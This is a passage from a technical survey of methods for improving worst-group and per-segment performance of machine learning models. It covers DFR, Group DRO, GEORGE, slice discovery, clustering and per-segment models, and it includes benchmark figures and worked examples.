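where |G| is the number of groups, n_g is the number of held-out examples in group g, z_i is the frozen network's representation of example i, and ℓ is the loss. The last term discourages large parameters.

Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, compare the worst-group accuracies of these methods and list the group labels that each one needs:

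| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| JTT | No | For tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| DFR | No | For fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Undersampling | Yes | For tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | For tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

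DFR does about as well as Group DRO on the two image datasets while using far fewer group labels. On Waterbirds it also has an advantage unrelated to the method, because it fits its last layer to validation data that contain 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training data.

Rudner and colleagues instead add a second loss to ordinary training, computed on validation examples with extra weight on rare groups. Before computing this loss, they shift the model's parameters slightly in the direction that increases it most, which favours solutions that still work when the parameters change slightly. They used 85% of the validation data for this loss and 15% for tuning, with group labels for both. Worst-group accuracy was 93.8% on Waterbirds, 90.2% on CelebA and 77.8% on MultiNLI. In a version that retrained only the last layer, leaving out the shift reduced worst-group accuracy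 on CelebA from 90.2% to 83.2%.

A linear model has no earlier layers to freeze, so DFR on the running example is the same as reweighting and also gives an excess error of 0.125 in both segments.

### The 2023 benchmark

Most results so far come from a few datasets with strong shortcuts. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training over 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random choices of settings, then trained three times with the best one.

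In the hardest version of the test, attributes were unknown in both training and validation, so methods designed for groups had to balance the classes instead. Worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 64.5% for Group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. Another method that retrains the last layer on balanced classes reached 66.1%.

DFR's average gain of 6.3 points does not reliably predict its gain on any single dataset. About nine tenths of the average gain comes from Waterbirds, CelebA and the chest X-ray collection CheXpert. On MultiNLI, DFR scored lower than ERM, at 63.8% compared with 66.4%.

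To find out which part of a network benefits, Yang and colleagues balanced the data either while training the feature extractor or while training the last layer. They grouped the datasets by their dominant type of shift and measured the change in worst-group accuracy from ERM, in percentage points:

| Dominant shift | Balanced feature training | Balanced last-layer training |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
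| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute unseen in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, ERM seems to learn good enough features but combine them badly in the last layer. When an attribute is rare, the network may not have learned good features for it, which would explain why only balanced feature training helped. If an attribute never occurs in training, these methods have no examples of it to reweight.

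Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose models without group labels. On six datasets, they compared several rules for when to stop training with the best choice in hindsight. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best choice on average, and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model predicts least well, reduced the average gap to only 1.8 points.

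Worst-class accuracy requires only the ordinary labels, so any developer can use it. But it can miss a group with low accuracy inside a class with high overall accuracy, and using it on CelebA lowered performance by 5.0 points.

Choosing models by worst-group accuracy can also make their positive predictions less reliable. On several datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of predictions of a given label that are correct). Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 50 of them and wrongly flags 18 healthy patients. Its accuracy is 50% on the ill and 98% on the healthy, and 74% of the patients it flags are ill. Another model finds 80 of the ill and wrongly flags 180 healthy patients. Its accuracy is 80% on both groups, but only 31% of the patients it flags are ill. If every flagged patient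 gets an invasive test, the model with the better worst-group accuracy may be the worse choice.

### Newer methods with fewer group labels

Recent work tries to avoid using group labels in the training data and sometimes in the validation data too. Wang and colleagues still use them for validation. After some initial training, they measure how much closer each example's representation in the network is to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. They split the examples at the median of this measure, expecting those that contradict the shortcut to fall in the lower half, and penalise differences between the losses on the two halves. They save several versions of the network during training, retrain the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

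Their worst-group accuracies were 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average of 87.0% is 3.1 points above the best earlier method with the same access to labels, though the earlier figures come from other papers' experiments. One controlled comparison suggests that much of the improvement comes from retraining the last layer. Retraining it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 90.3% when the network in training supplied the split, and from 69.0% to 90.6% when a separate, frozen network supplied it.

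**Generated data** can take the place of real balanced data. Luo and colleagues use no group labels in training or model selection. They cluster the training images to obtain approximate groups, and then adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of each class and cluster. From these they make extra training images, mostly for rare clusters, and a balanced set for retraining the last layer. They tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs in which the furniture or other objects nearby can mislead a model. The worst-group accuracies show what each step contributes:

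| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the real images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| ERM with generated images added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| ERM on the real images, last layer retrained on generated images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Both steps | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

The third row shows the best result from three sizes of generated image set. On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining the last layer produces most of the gain, while the extra training images matter more on MetaShift. The content of the images also matters. When Luo and colleagues added the same number of images generated from the class name alone, worst-group accuracy fell slightly on Waterbirds and CelebA.

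On CelebA, retraining on generated images did better than retraining on real balanced images, which gave 62.8%. But this comparison used a simplified form of DFR, without its usual repeated sampling, and full DFR reaches 88.3% on the same dataset.

**Low-rank adaptation** limits how far the last layer can change. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, train a model by ERM on 80% of the training data and correct it with the other 20%. Each example i in the second part gets a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and γ sets how strongly the weights favour likely mistakes. They then find the few directions in the model's representation along which the weighted examples vary most. If V holds these k directions as columns and z(x) is the representation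 of input x, the corrected class scores are

f(x) + AᵀVᵀz(x),

where f(x) contains the original scores and the small matrix A is the only part that they train.

In tests with no group labels for training or model selection, settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy. The method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 75.3% on CheXpert. Letting the whole last layer change gave 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert, so restricting what can change in that layer seems to help. The method cannot add features that the original network never learned, and mislabelled examples can mislead it because they look like the model's mistakes.

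On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, ERM already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. The low-rank method reached 94.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the other methods did worse than ERM, including JTT at 67.2%. These methods can therefore lower worst-group accuracy when no group is doing badly under ERM.

### Groups missing from the list

Methods that use group labels protect only the groups listed. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, for any division of a population into two or more groups, omitting at least one of the groups from Group DRO has one of two results. Either the ERM model is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO brings no improvement, or some Group DRO solution has a higher error on the omitted group than ERM does.

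This harm can arise in the running example if there is a third segment, too small to affect the pooled fit, whose coefficients are as far from θ_A as θ_B is, but in the opposite direction. Its excess error under the pooled model is 1.1² × 0.5 = 0.605. If the developer knows only about A and B and moves the model to the midpoint of θ_A and θ_B, the third segment's excess error rises to 1.5² × 0.5 = 1.125.

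To imitate this situation, Gourabathina and colleagues revealed one attribute for model selection, then tested on groups that also involved other attributes. On CivilComments, for example, they chose settings using comments about one identity group and measured accuracy on all the identity groups. Their method scored between 65.2% and 66.8%, depending on the identity revealed, compared with 62.9% to 66.7% for Group DRO and 48.0% for ERM. It came first in six of nine such tests on four datasets. It was no longer clearly ahead when all groups were known for model selection. On CelebA it reached 85.0%, while a method that infers the groups and uses the labels only for tuning reached 89.4%.

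### Tabular foundation models

Large pretrained models for tabular data, such as TabPFN, make predictions by comparing a new case with labelled examples. The model gives each example an attention weight, with all weights summing to one, and the predicted probability of a label is the total weight of the examples with that label. A patient from a rare group may therefore get a prediction based mostly on patients from other groups.

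Kim and colleagues change only the small part of TabPFN that helps determine these weights, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. They cluster the examples within each label to form approximate groups, then train this part with Group DRO. They use no true group labels for training or model selection. In a simulation, the median share of attention from minority cases that went to their own group rose from 23% to 56%.

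On five public datasets on subjects such as income, bank marketing and credit default, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean accuracy over groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. The training objective seems to matter much more than the choice of parameters, because training the same parameters with ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.3%, while training the whole model with Group DRO gave 69.0%. Since the clusters lie within labels, the method can also give more weight to the rarer label, so some of the gain may come from correcting class imbalance.

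On census income data, average worst-group accuracy within three states rose from 66.8% to 71.1%, but in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. It also fell, from 71.9% to 66.4%, when Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan. These were the only two cases in which the original model's worst-group accuracy was above 70%. In the other nine cases, which include the five public datasets, it was below 65% and the adaptation improved it. As with GRACE, a developer should check that the model has a weak group before adapting it.

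### Collecting data by group

Pan and colleagues show that developers who can collect new training data often don't need equal numbers from every group. They analyse a linear classifier with two kinds of features, one tied to the label and one tied to another attribute, and calculate its accuracy on each group for any training mixture. Training on the balanced mixture gives an adjusted accuracy (the mean accuracy over the groups) of 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixtures they tried reach at least 91.8%.

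Some unbalanced mixtures do just as well because the attribute carries no information about the label when both labels are equally common and the attribute is as common in one label as in the other. The best classifier then ignores the attribute. In this model, the best classifier is the same whether half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds appear on land or nine tenths of each do.

The formula for accuracy also shows which change in the mixture would raise adjusted accuracy fastest. Pan and colleagues tested the rule of making that change on versions of Waterbirds, UrbanCars, CelebA and CivilComments in which they controlled the size of each group. From three starting mixtures, adjusted accuracy rose faster when they followed the rule than when they moved straight towards balance. They picked those mixtures because the theory predicted a large difference, so the usual benefit is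 probably smaller. The rule requires a group label for every training example and an estimate of how easily the model can tell the attributes apart.

The rule can also guide resampling when no new data are available. On one unbalanced version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without resampling, 36.6% with oversampling to full balance and 54.1% with oversampling to the mixture given by the rule.

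More data cannot resolve a conflict between rules. In the running example, a developer could make the two segments the same size by collecting more people from B, equal in number to 80% of the original sample. The pooled model would then have less random error than a reweighted one, but it would still approach the midpoint and leave an excess error of 0.125 in each segment.

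## Finding the segments

No set of training weights lets one linear model follow two conflicting rules. To treat segment B differently, a developer has to know that B exists and recognise its members at prediction time. There are four common ways to obtain segments:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | Recorded attributes | An expert names the attributes that matter | Named segments, such as patients over eighty | Misses combinations and unrecorded attributes |
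| Clustering | Inputs without outcomes | An algorithm puts similar inputs together | Clusters, often without an obvious meaning | People with similar inputs may follow different rules |
| Outcome-based partition | Inputs and outcomes | An algorithm fits several models and decides which cases each one covers | Segments with a model for each | Easily fits noise |
| Error search | Inputs, outcomes and a trained model's predictions | An algorithm looks for regions of high error | A ranked list of weak segments | Some segments look weak by chance |

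### When dividing the population helps

Dividing the population helps only if the labelling rule or the model's error differs between the parts. In the running example, suppose a developer fits a separate linear model to each part, with plenty of data. If B makes up a share b of some part, the model for that part lies a fraction b of the way from θ_A to θ_B, and its average excess error is

(1 − b) × b² × 0.5 + b × (1 − b)² × 0.5 = 0.5b(1 − b).

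For the whole population, b is 0.1 and the excess error is 0.045. If b is also 0.1 in every part, the excess error stays at 0.045 however many parts there are. It falls only if some parts contain a larger share of B than others.

A rough division can still help. Suppose nobody recorded the segment, but the data show whether each person lives in the north or the south, which is unrelated to the 20 features. If 90% of B and 10% of A live in the north, the two segments are equally common there, while B makes up only about 1.2% of the south. With unlimited data, the excess errors are:

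| | Excess error in A | Excess error in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| One model per region | 0.013 | 0.161 | 0.027 |
| One model per segment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the region removes 60% of B's excess error. But excess error rises from 0.405 to 0.488 for the tenth of B living in the south, because their model now matches A's rule almost exactly.

### Attributes chosen by experts

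An expert can list attributes that are likely to matter, such as age, hospital or language, and the developer can then measure the model's error for each value. The resulting segments have clear meanings and are easy to recognise. But looking at one attribute at a time can miss a combination on which the model performs poorly, as with age and race in the warfarin model that Li and colleagues studied.

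The attribute that matters may also be missing from the records. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues introduced the term "hidden stratification" for this problem in medical imaging, where a model can do much worse on some unlabelled subtypes of a disease than on others. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one of their examples, in which models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. The models often made mistakes on X-rays without a drain, where missing a collapsed lung could be life-threatening because the patient may not have been treated yet.

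X-rays that show no drain are a segment if a person or another model can tell whether a drain is present. X-rays that show a collapsed lung and no drain are a group but not a segment, like waterbirds on land.

Language models can fill in some missing attributes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to mark the examples that meet a criterion. The user still has to think of the criterion and describe it in ordinary words.

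### Clustering the inputs

Clustering does not require anyone to guess the attributes. The most common method, k-means, puts people with similar inputs together as follows:

1. Choose the number of clusters, k, and a starting centre for each.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes cluster.

These steps reduce the total squared distance between people and their centres,

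Σ_j Σ_{i in S_j} ‖x_i − m_j‖²,

where S_j is cluster j and m_j is its centre. The result depends on the starting centres, so developers usually try several sets and keep the best. It also depends on the units, because a weight in grams varies far more than the same weight in kilograms and so has much more influence on the distances. A new person joins the cluster with the nearest centre.

A Gaussian mixture instead treats the inputs as draws from k bell-shaped distributions:

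p(x) = Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, Σ_j),

where π_j is the share of cluster j, μ_j its mean and Σ_j its covariance matrix, which describes its spread and shape. The usual fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that each person belongs to each cluster, then uses those probabilities as weights to update the shares, means and covariances.

K-means and a Gaussian mixture can put the same person in different clusters. Suppose a single feature has two clusters with means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1, containing 90% and 10% of people. With centres at those means, k-means puts the boundary at 2. A person at 2 is equally far from both means but, under the mixture, has a 90% chance of belonging to the larger cluster. The mixture's boundary is at about 2.55.

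In the running example, neither method can find A and B from the 20 features, because the features have the same distribution in both segments. Fitting a model to each cluster would not reduce the error, and with limited data would increase it, because each model would have fewer examples.

*Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (Vilsmeier, Eibensteiner and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 publications that combine clustering with a model of an outcome. It likewise concludes that clusters improve predictions only if they correspond to real differences in outcomes, and otherwise add noise. In one study, researchers divided 794 patients into five clusters by their brain-wave recordings and trained a neural network for each cluster to classify sleep stages. The five networks did better than one network trained on everyone.

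In another study, researchers clustered the data with k-means, fitted a model in each cluster and averaged the predictions over several values of k. This beat a single model on most of the 11 datasets. Such gains can occur even if the population does not contain distinct kinds of people, because several linear models can approximate one curved relationship and averaging predictions often reduces error by itself.

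### Partitions that use the outcome

A model tree divides people by their attributes and fits a linear model in each final branch. In a simple version, the algorithm tries each possible split, fits a model on either side and keeps the split that reduces the total squared error most. It then repeats this within each branch until no split reduces the error enough or the branches become too small. The splits give simple rules for assigning new people to segments.

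In the running example, a tree could find the segments if the data included a variable for segment membership. With unlimited data, splitting on that variable would reduce the mean squared error from 1.045 to 1. Splitting on one of the 20 features would not reduce it, because B would make up 10% of both branches.

A mixture of regressions does not need a variable that separates the segments. It assumes that outcomes follow one of k rules:

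p(y | x) = Σ_j π_j(x) p_j(y | x, θ_j),

where π_j(x) is the probability that a person with inputs x follows rule j. As with a Gaussian mixture, the algorithm alternates between estimating who follows which rule and refitting the rules.

With enough data, this method could recover θ_A and θ_B in the running example, but it could rarely identify members of B. The two rules' predictions typically differ by about 0.7, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Even if we knew the exact coefficients and the person's outcome, a member of B whose two predictions differ by 0.7 would look more likely to belong to B than to A only about 0.3% of the time. Before the outcome is known, the pooled model still gives the best prediction.

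Using the outcome to find segments can also create them out of noise. Suppose outcomes are normal noise with variance 1, and an algorithm assigns each person to whichever of two constant predictions is closer to their outcome. The best two constants are about −0.8 and 0.8, which reduce the training error from 1 to 0.36. The data contain no real segments, and the improvement disappears for new people because their outcomes are unknown.

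Cluster-aware supervised learning, another method that Vilsmeier and colleagues describe, limits this problem by minimising

Σ_i Σ_j s_ij [L_j(y_i, x_i, θ_j) + λD_j(x_i, m_j)],

where s_ij is 1 if person i is in cluster j and 0 otherwise. L_j is the loss of that cluster's model and D_j is the distance from the person's inputs to the cluster's centre. If λ is zero, people go wherever the model fits their outcome best. A very large λ gives ordinary clustering followed by a separate model for each cluster. New people join the nearest centre, so a developer can choose λ by its error on held-out data.

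Vilsmeier and colleagues call a method outcome-informed if it uses outcomes to form the clusters, and outcome-agnostic if it uses only the inputs. Of the 28 publications with outcome-informed methods, 27 appeared in statistics journals. All the publications in biomedical and public-health journals used outcome-agnostic methods. Using the outcome may produce more relevant clusters, while ignoring it may reduce overfitting. Their review found no study that compared the two approaches, so clinical researchers' preference for outcome-agnostic methods is not based on evidence that these methods predict better.

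### Comparing local and global coefficients

Model trees split the data so that the model in each branch fits well, which may not show where a global model fails. Behrens, Stolz and colleagues (2026) start from the global model instead in *Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation*. They studied 217 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The outcome was a score from 0 to 100 for how much the illness impairs a patient's life.

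A neural network compressed 76 measurements into four dimensions, chosen to preserve both the measurements and their relation to the outcome. One global linear model was then fitted to the 173 patients in the training set, along with a local model for each patient that gave more weight to similar patients. A patient was flagged if a local coefficient fell outside the global coefficient's 95% confidence interval. Patients with the same kind of deviation formed a subgroup.

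For one subgroup of 30 patients, the root mean squared error fell from 0.83 with the global model to 0.73 with local models. These figures are in standard deviations of the outcome, so the error fell from about 16 points to 14 on the 100-point scale. For the other 143 patients, local models reduced the error from 0.73 to 0.68. In a second subgroup, of 20 patients, the error fell from 0.99 to 0.83.

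The evidence that these subgroups need their own models is weak. Behrens and colleagues measured the improvements on the same patients they had used to fit the models and find the subgroups, and a more flexible model usually fits its training data better. Local coefficients are also estimated from fewer patients, so some will fall outside the global interval by chance. The six test patients from each subgroup resembled the training patients in that subgroup, but six are too few to measure a change in error reliably.

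### Searching for high error

Slice discovery searches for parts of the data where a trained model does badly. A slice is a set of examples that share an attribute, so it can be a segment or only a group. *GH-ESD* (2025) defines an error slice in the usual way, as one whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold. In the running example, the pooled model's error is 1.405 in B and 1.045 overall, so B is an error slice if the threshold is below 0.36.

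For data with recorded attributes, SliceLine searches combinations systematically. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes its steps:

1. Form a slice for each value of each attribute, such as all men.
2. Discard slices below a minimum size.
3. Score the rest by their error and size, and keep a list of the worst.
4. Combine attributes, such as men whose bodies are partly hidden in the picture, and update the list.
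5. Continue up to a chosen number of attributes.

With ten attributes of five values each, there are 50 slices with one attribute, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. The algorithm saves time by skipping every slice inside one that is too small, since those must be too small as well. *HiBug2* (2025) also uses a minimum size to limit its search.

SliceLine cannot distinguish noise from a conflicting rule, so the developer should also check whether the features predict the residuals in a weak slice.

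### Clusters inside a trained network

Images and text often have no recorded attributes to combine. In 2020, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues addressed this problem in *No Subclass Left Behind* with a method called GEORGE. They reasoned that if a network does worse on one subtype of a class than on another, it must represent the two at least somewhat differently, since examples with the same representation get the same prediction.

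GEORGE first trains a network by ERM and takes each example's representation from just before the last layer. It reduces the dimension of these representations and clusters each class separately. Standard k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, which frequently had low accuracy, so Sohoni and colleagues divided the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out those that looked spurious. They then trained a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and chose when to stop by the worst cluster's validation accuracy.

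They compared GEORGE with ERM and with Group DRO, which used the true subtype labels. The first three rows below show worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of handwritten digits in which they made the digit 8 rare. The last two rows, on skin lesions, show the chance that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one of the stated type.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
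|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Skin lesions, no coloured patch | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| Skin lesions, biopsy needed | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.876 |

The 2020 paper reports a maximum gain of 14 points, though the largest difference in these results is 12.9. A 2022 revision reports 22 points, from a Waterbirds result in which ERM scored 60.7% and GEORGE 83.3%. For that result, Sohoni and colleagues chose the stopping point on validation data in which the rare groups were more common than in training. Without that advantage, the gains in the revision were 12.9 points on Waterbirds and 13.4 on CelebA, so about 13 points is a fairer maximum.

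The clusters were far from pure. In the 2020 results, the cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained 95% of them, but they made up only 15% of that cluster. This was still three times their 5% share of all waterbirds, and Group DRO can use a cluster in which a rare group is overrepresented. In the revision, clustering representations from a separately pretrained network raised the share of blond men in the best-matching CelebA cluster from 14% to 93%. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 53.7% to 87.3%. On the other datasets, the pretrained representations did worse than GEORGE's own.

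The clusters can also reveal a problem without any retraining. On Waterbirds, the ERM network's accuracy was 97.3% on average but 76.8% on the worst cluster. That gap was a clear warning, although accuracy on the worst true group was even lower, at 63.3%. Nearly half of the benign skin lesion images contained a brightly coloured patch that made them easy to classify. In 60% of runs, GEORGE also separated most of the harder lesions that had needed a biopsy, a subtype not among the class labels.

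GEORGE clusters images within each class, so its clusters are groups, not segments. They can be used to guide the training of a single model, but not to choose which of several separate models should handle a new image.

### Finding and describing weak slices

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, also describes the slices it finds. It uses a network that represents images and text in the same space, then fits a mixture model to the representations, the true labels and the predictions of the model being evaluated together. Examples fall into the same slice if they look alike and the evaluated model makes similar mistakes on them. Domino then describes each slice with text that lies close to it in the shared space, such as "a photo of skies without birds".

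To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with known weak slices in photographs, X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Some slices were rare in training, some contradicted a misleading correlation and others had many wrong labels. Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. It missed nearly two thirds of the slices, so its failure to find a weak slice is poor evidence that a model has none.

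*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent method for models that first predict concepts people understand, such as "dark skin", and then predict the class from those concepts. It selects the concepts that contribute most to mistakes and fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's scores for those concepts on misclassified validation examples. It describes each resulting slice by the concepts that most affect whether an example belongs to it. In the paper's tests, this recovered known biases better than earlier methods.

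CB-SLICE clusters only the model's mistakes, so it doesn't give a segment's error rate. Thirty mistakes among 40 similar cases matter much more than 30 among 4,000. The developer therefore also has to count the similar cases that the model got right.

Other recent methods use human knowledge to guide the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses toxic comments to test methods that choose which examples a person should label as in or out of a slice. The aim is to identify the rest of the slice from a few labels. *GH-ESD* starts from a hypothesis about what causes mistakes and checks whether the error keeps rising as examples fit the hypothesis more closely. A steady rise is more convincing than a single high-error cluster because it is less likely to occur by chance.

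### Stable clusters

Clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the population has any, so a developer should check whether small changes to the data or the method produce the same clusters. Behrens and colleagues repeated their analysis with 15 random starting points for the neural network, and largely the same patients stood out each time. This rules out an unlucky starting point as the explanation, but every run used the same patients, so a chance pattern in that sample would reappear each time.

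In one example from *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) predicted the fuel economy of 157 cars by fitting a separate linear model for each car. Each fit gave more weight to training cars for which a more flexible model predicted similar fuel economy. Grouping the cars by their models' coefficients produced three clusters. The number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars and engine displacement among the most efficient, while a single linear model used neither variable.

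Craig and colleagues then added small random disturbances to the fitting problem, refitted all the models and clustered the cars again, 100 times. The similarity of two cars is the share of the 100 clusterings that put them together, and a final clustering based on these similarities gives the stable groups. But every refit uses the same training cars with the same weights, so they do not test whether a new sample would produce the same groups.

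Bootstrapping tests this more directly. Vilsmeier and colleagues describe ClustALL, a method that produces many clusterings and repeats each on 1,000 random resamples of the patients. It compares clusters by the Jaccard index, the number of people in both clusters divided by the number in either. If clusters of 100 and 90 people share 80 members, the index is 80 / 110 = 0.73. ClustALL discards clusterings that score below 0.85. For 766 patients with liver disease, five different clusterings remained, so the researchers could not choose among them by stability alone.

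### Choosing the number of clusters

The k-means objective cannot choose k, because the best possible total distance never rises as k increases and reaches zero when everyone has their own cluster. One alternative is the silhouette score, which compares each person's average distance to members of their own cluster, d_own, with their average distance to the nearest other cluster, d_other:

(d_other − d_own) / max(d_own, d_other).

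The developer picks the k with the highest average score. GEORGE uses a version of this rule, as do Craig and colleagues. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so it can never show that the population should not be split.

For mixtures, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can compare one cluster with several. It is −2 log L + p log n, where L is the likelihood of the data, p the number of parameters and n the number of people, and lower values are better. With 20 features, each additional Gaussian cluster adds 231 parameters, so in a dataset of 1,000 people it must raise the log-likelihood by about 800 to lower the BIC. *CASPER* (2026) describes one method that uses BIC to choose the number of clusters separately for positive and negative cases.

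When applied to the inputs, both criteria measure how well the clusters describe those inputs, which may have nothing to do with the labelling rule. To improve prediction, the developer should compare held-out prediction errors for several values of k, including k = 1. Only five of the 55 publications in the review by Vilsmeier and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeats this comparison on different parts of the data. Eleven fixed k in advance.

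### Testing the worst segment on new data

Like the worst-group score, the score of the worst segment in a search tends to be too low. With 20 segments, each with a true accuracy of 80% and 50 test cases, the lowest score averages about 69%. The chance that at least one segment scores 70% or lower is 71%, although it is only 6% for any particular segment. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced the early search tool Slice Finder, warned about this problem. The problem is much worse when a search covers thousands of combinations.

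One solution is to require stronger evidence before flagging a segment. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the developer can flag only scores so low that a segment with 80% accuracy would have a probability of at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 of scoring that low. With 50 cases, this means a score of 60% or lower. But a segment with a true accuracy of 70% would score that low only about 8% of the time, so the developer would miss most segments that really are weak.

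The other solution is to split the data into three parts. The developer trains the model on the first, finds the segments in the second and measures performance on the chosen segment in the third. The developer must make any choices about the number of clusters or the minimum segment size before the third step. Eyuboglu and colleagues follow this order. They find slices in validation data and measure how well those slices match the true ones in test data. Li and colleagues also split their data, using one part to predict which people have the highest error and another to estimate the error of the worst subpopulation.

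In the example, the model's score on 50 new cases from the apparently worst segment would average 80%. The developer can also collect new cases only from that segment, which makes a larger test practical. With about 155 new cases, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect a true accuracy of 70% nine times out of ten.

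## Training a separate model for each segment

Once a developer can recognise the segments at prediction time, the most direct way to handle conflicting labelling rules is to give each segment its own model:

1. Assign each training example to a segment.
2. Fit one model to each segment's examples alone.
3. For each new case, work out the segment from the inputs and use that segment's model.

If s(x) is the segment of input x and f_s is the model for segment s, the prediction is f_{s(x)}(x). The models usually come from the same class, such as linear models, but they don't have to.

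### The guarantee with unlimited data

With unlimited data, step 2 finds the model in class F with the lowest error on each segment. No other model in F can have a lower error there, so for every global model f in F and every segment s,

R_s(f_s) ≤ R_s(f).

Multiplying each inequality by the segment's share β_s in deployment and adding them up gives

Σ_s β_s R_s(f_s) ≤ Σ_s β_s R_s(f).

This holds for any shares, so the developer does not have to forecast them. In the running example, separate linear models have zero excess error in both segments, so the average stays at zero however large B becomes. The best single model for an unknown mix has an excess error of 0.125 in each segment.

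The guarantee covers changes in the sizes of the segments but not changes inside them. It also requires enough data to find each f_s, and a small segment may not have enough.

### The benefit of splitting

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, measure how much separate models can gain over a single model that does not receive the segment as an input. If L_s(h) is the loss of model h in segment s, the benefit of splitting is

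min_h max_s L_s(h) − max_s min_h L_s(h).

The min-max on the left is the worst-off segment's loss under the best single model. The max-min on the right is the worst-off segment's loss when each segment has its own best model.

With unlimited data, the highest segment loss under separate models cannot exceed the highest under the best single model. Any single model's loss on a segment is at least the lowest loss that any model could reach there, so its highest segment loss is at least the highest of those minimums. This also holds if all the models must come from the same class, such as logistic regressions.

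In the running example, the best single model has a total error of 1.125 in both segments and separate models have an error of 1, so the benefit is 0.125.

The measure can miss an improvement in a segment that is not the worst off. If the noise variance in B were 2 instead of 1, the best single model by this measure would be B's own model, as with group DRO. Separate models would lower A's error from 1.5 to 1 but leave B's at 2, so the benefit of splitting would be zero. Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by measuring how far predictions are from the true probability of the outcome, which excludes the noise.

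### When splitting helps most

Two things determine the benefit when there is no limit on data or on the kind of model: how much the labelling rules differ, and how similar the inputs are. Let y_s(x) be the probability of a "yes" for someone in segment s with inputs x. Let D be the total variation distance between the two segments' inputs, which is 0 if the inputs have the same distribution and 1 if no input can occur in both segments. For absolute loss, Wang and colleagues prove that the benefit is at most

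√(E[(y_1(X) − y_0(X))²]) × √(1 − D),

where the average can be over either segment.

The first factor is zero if the segments share the same rule, because a single model can fit it. The second factor is zero if the segments' inputs never overlap, because a single model can fit each segment's rule in that segment's region.

Splitting helps most when the segments have different rules but similar inputs. If the inputs have the same distribution, the benefit is exactly half the average disagreement between the rules. Suppose the two rules differ by 40 percentage points for every patient. The best single model predicts the midpoint and is 20 points off for everyone, while separate models can be exactly right. The running example is like this, so no model that uses only the 20 features can predict well for both segments.

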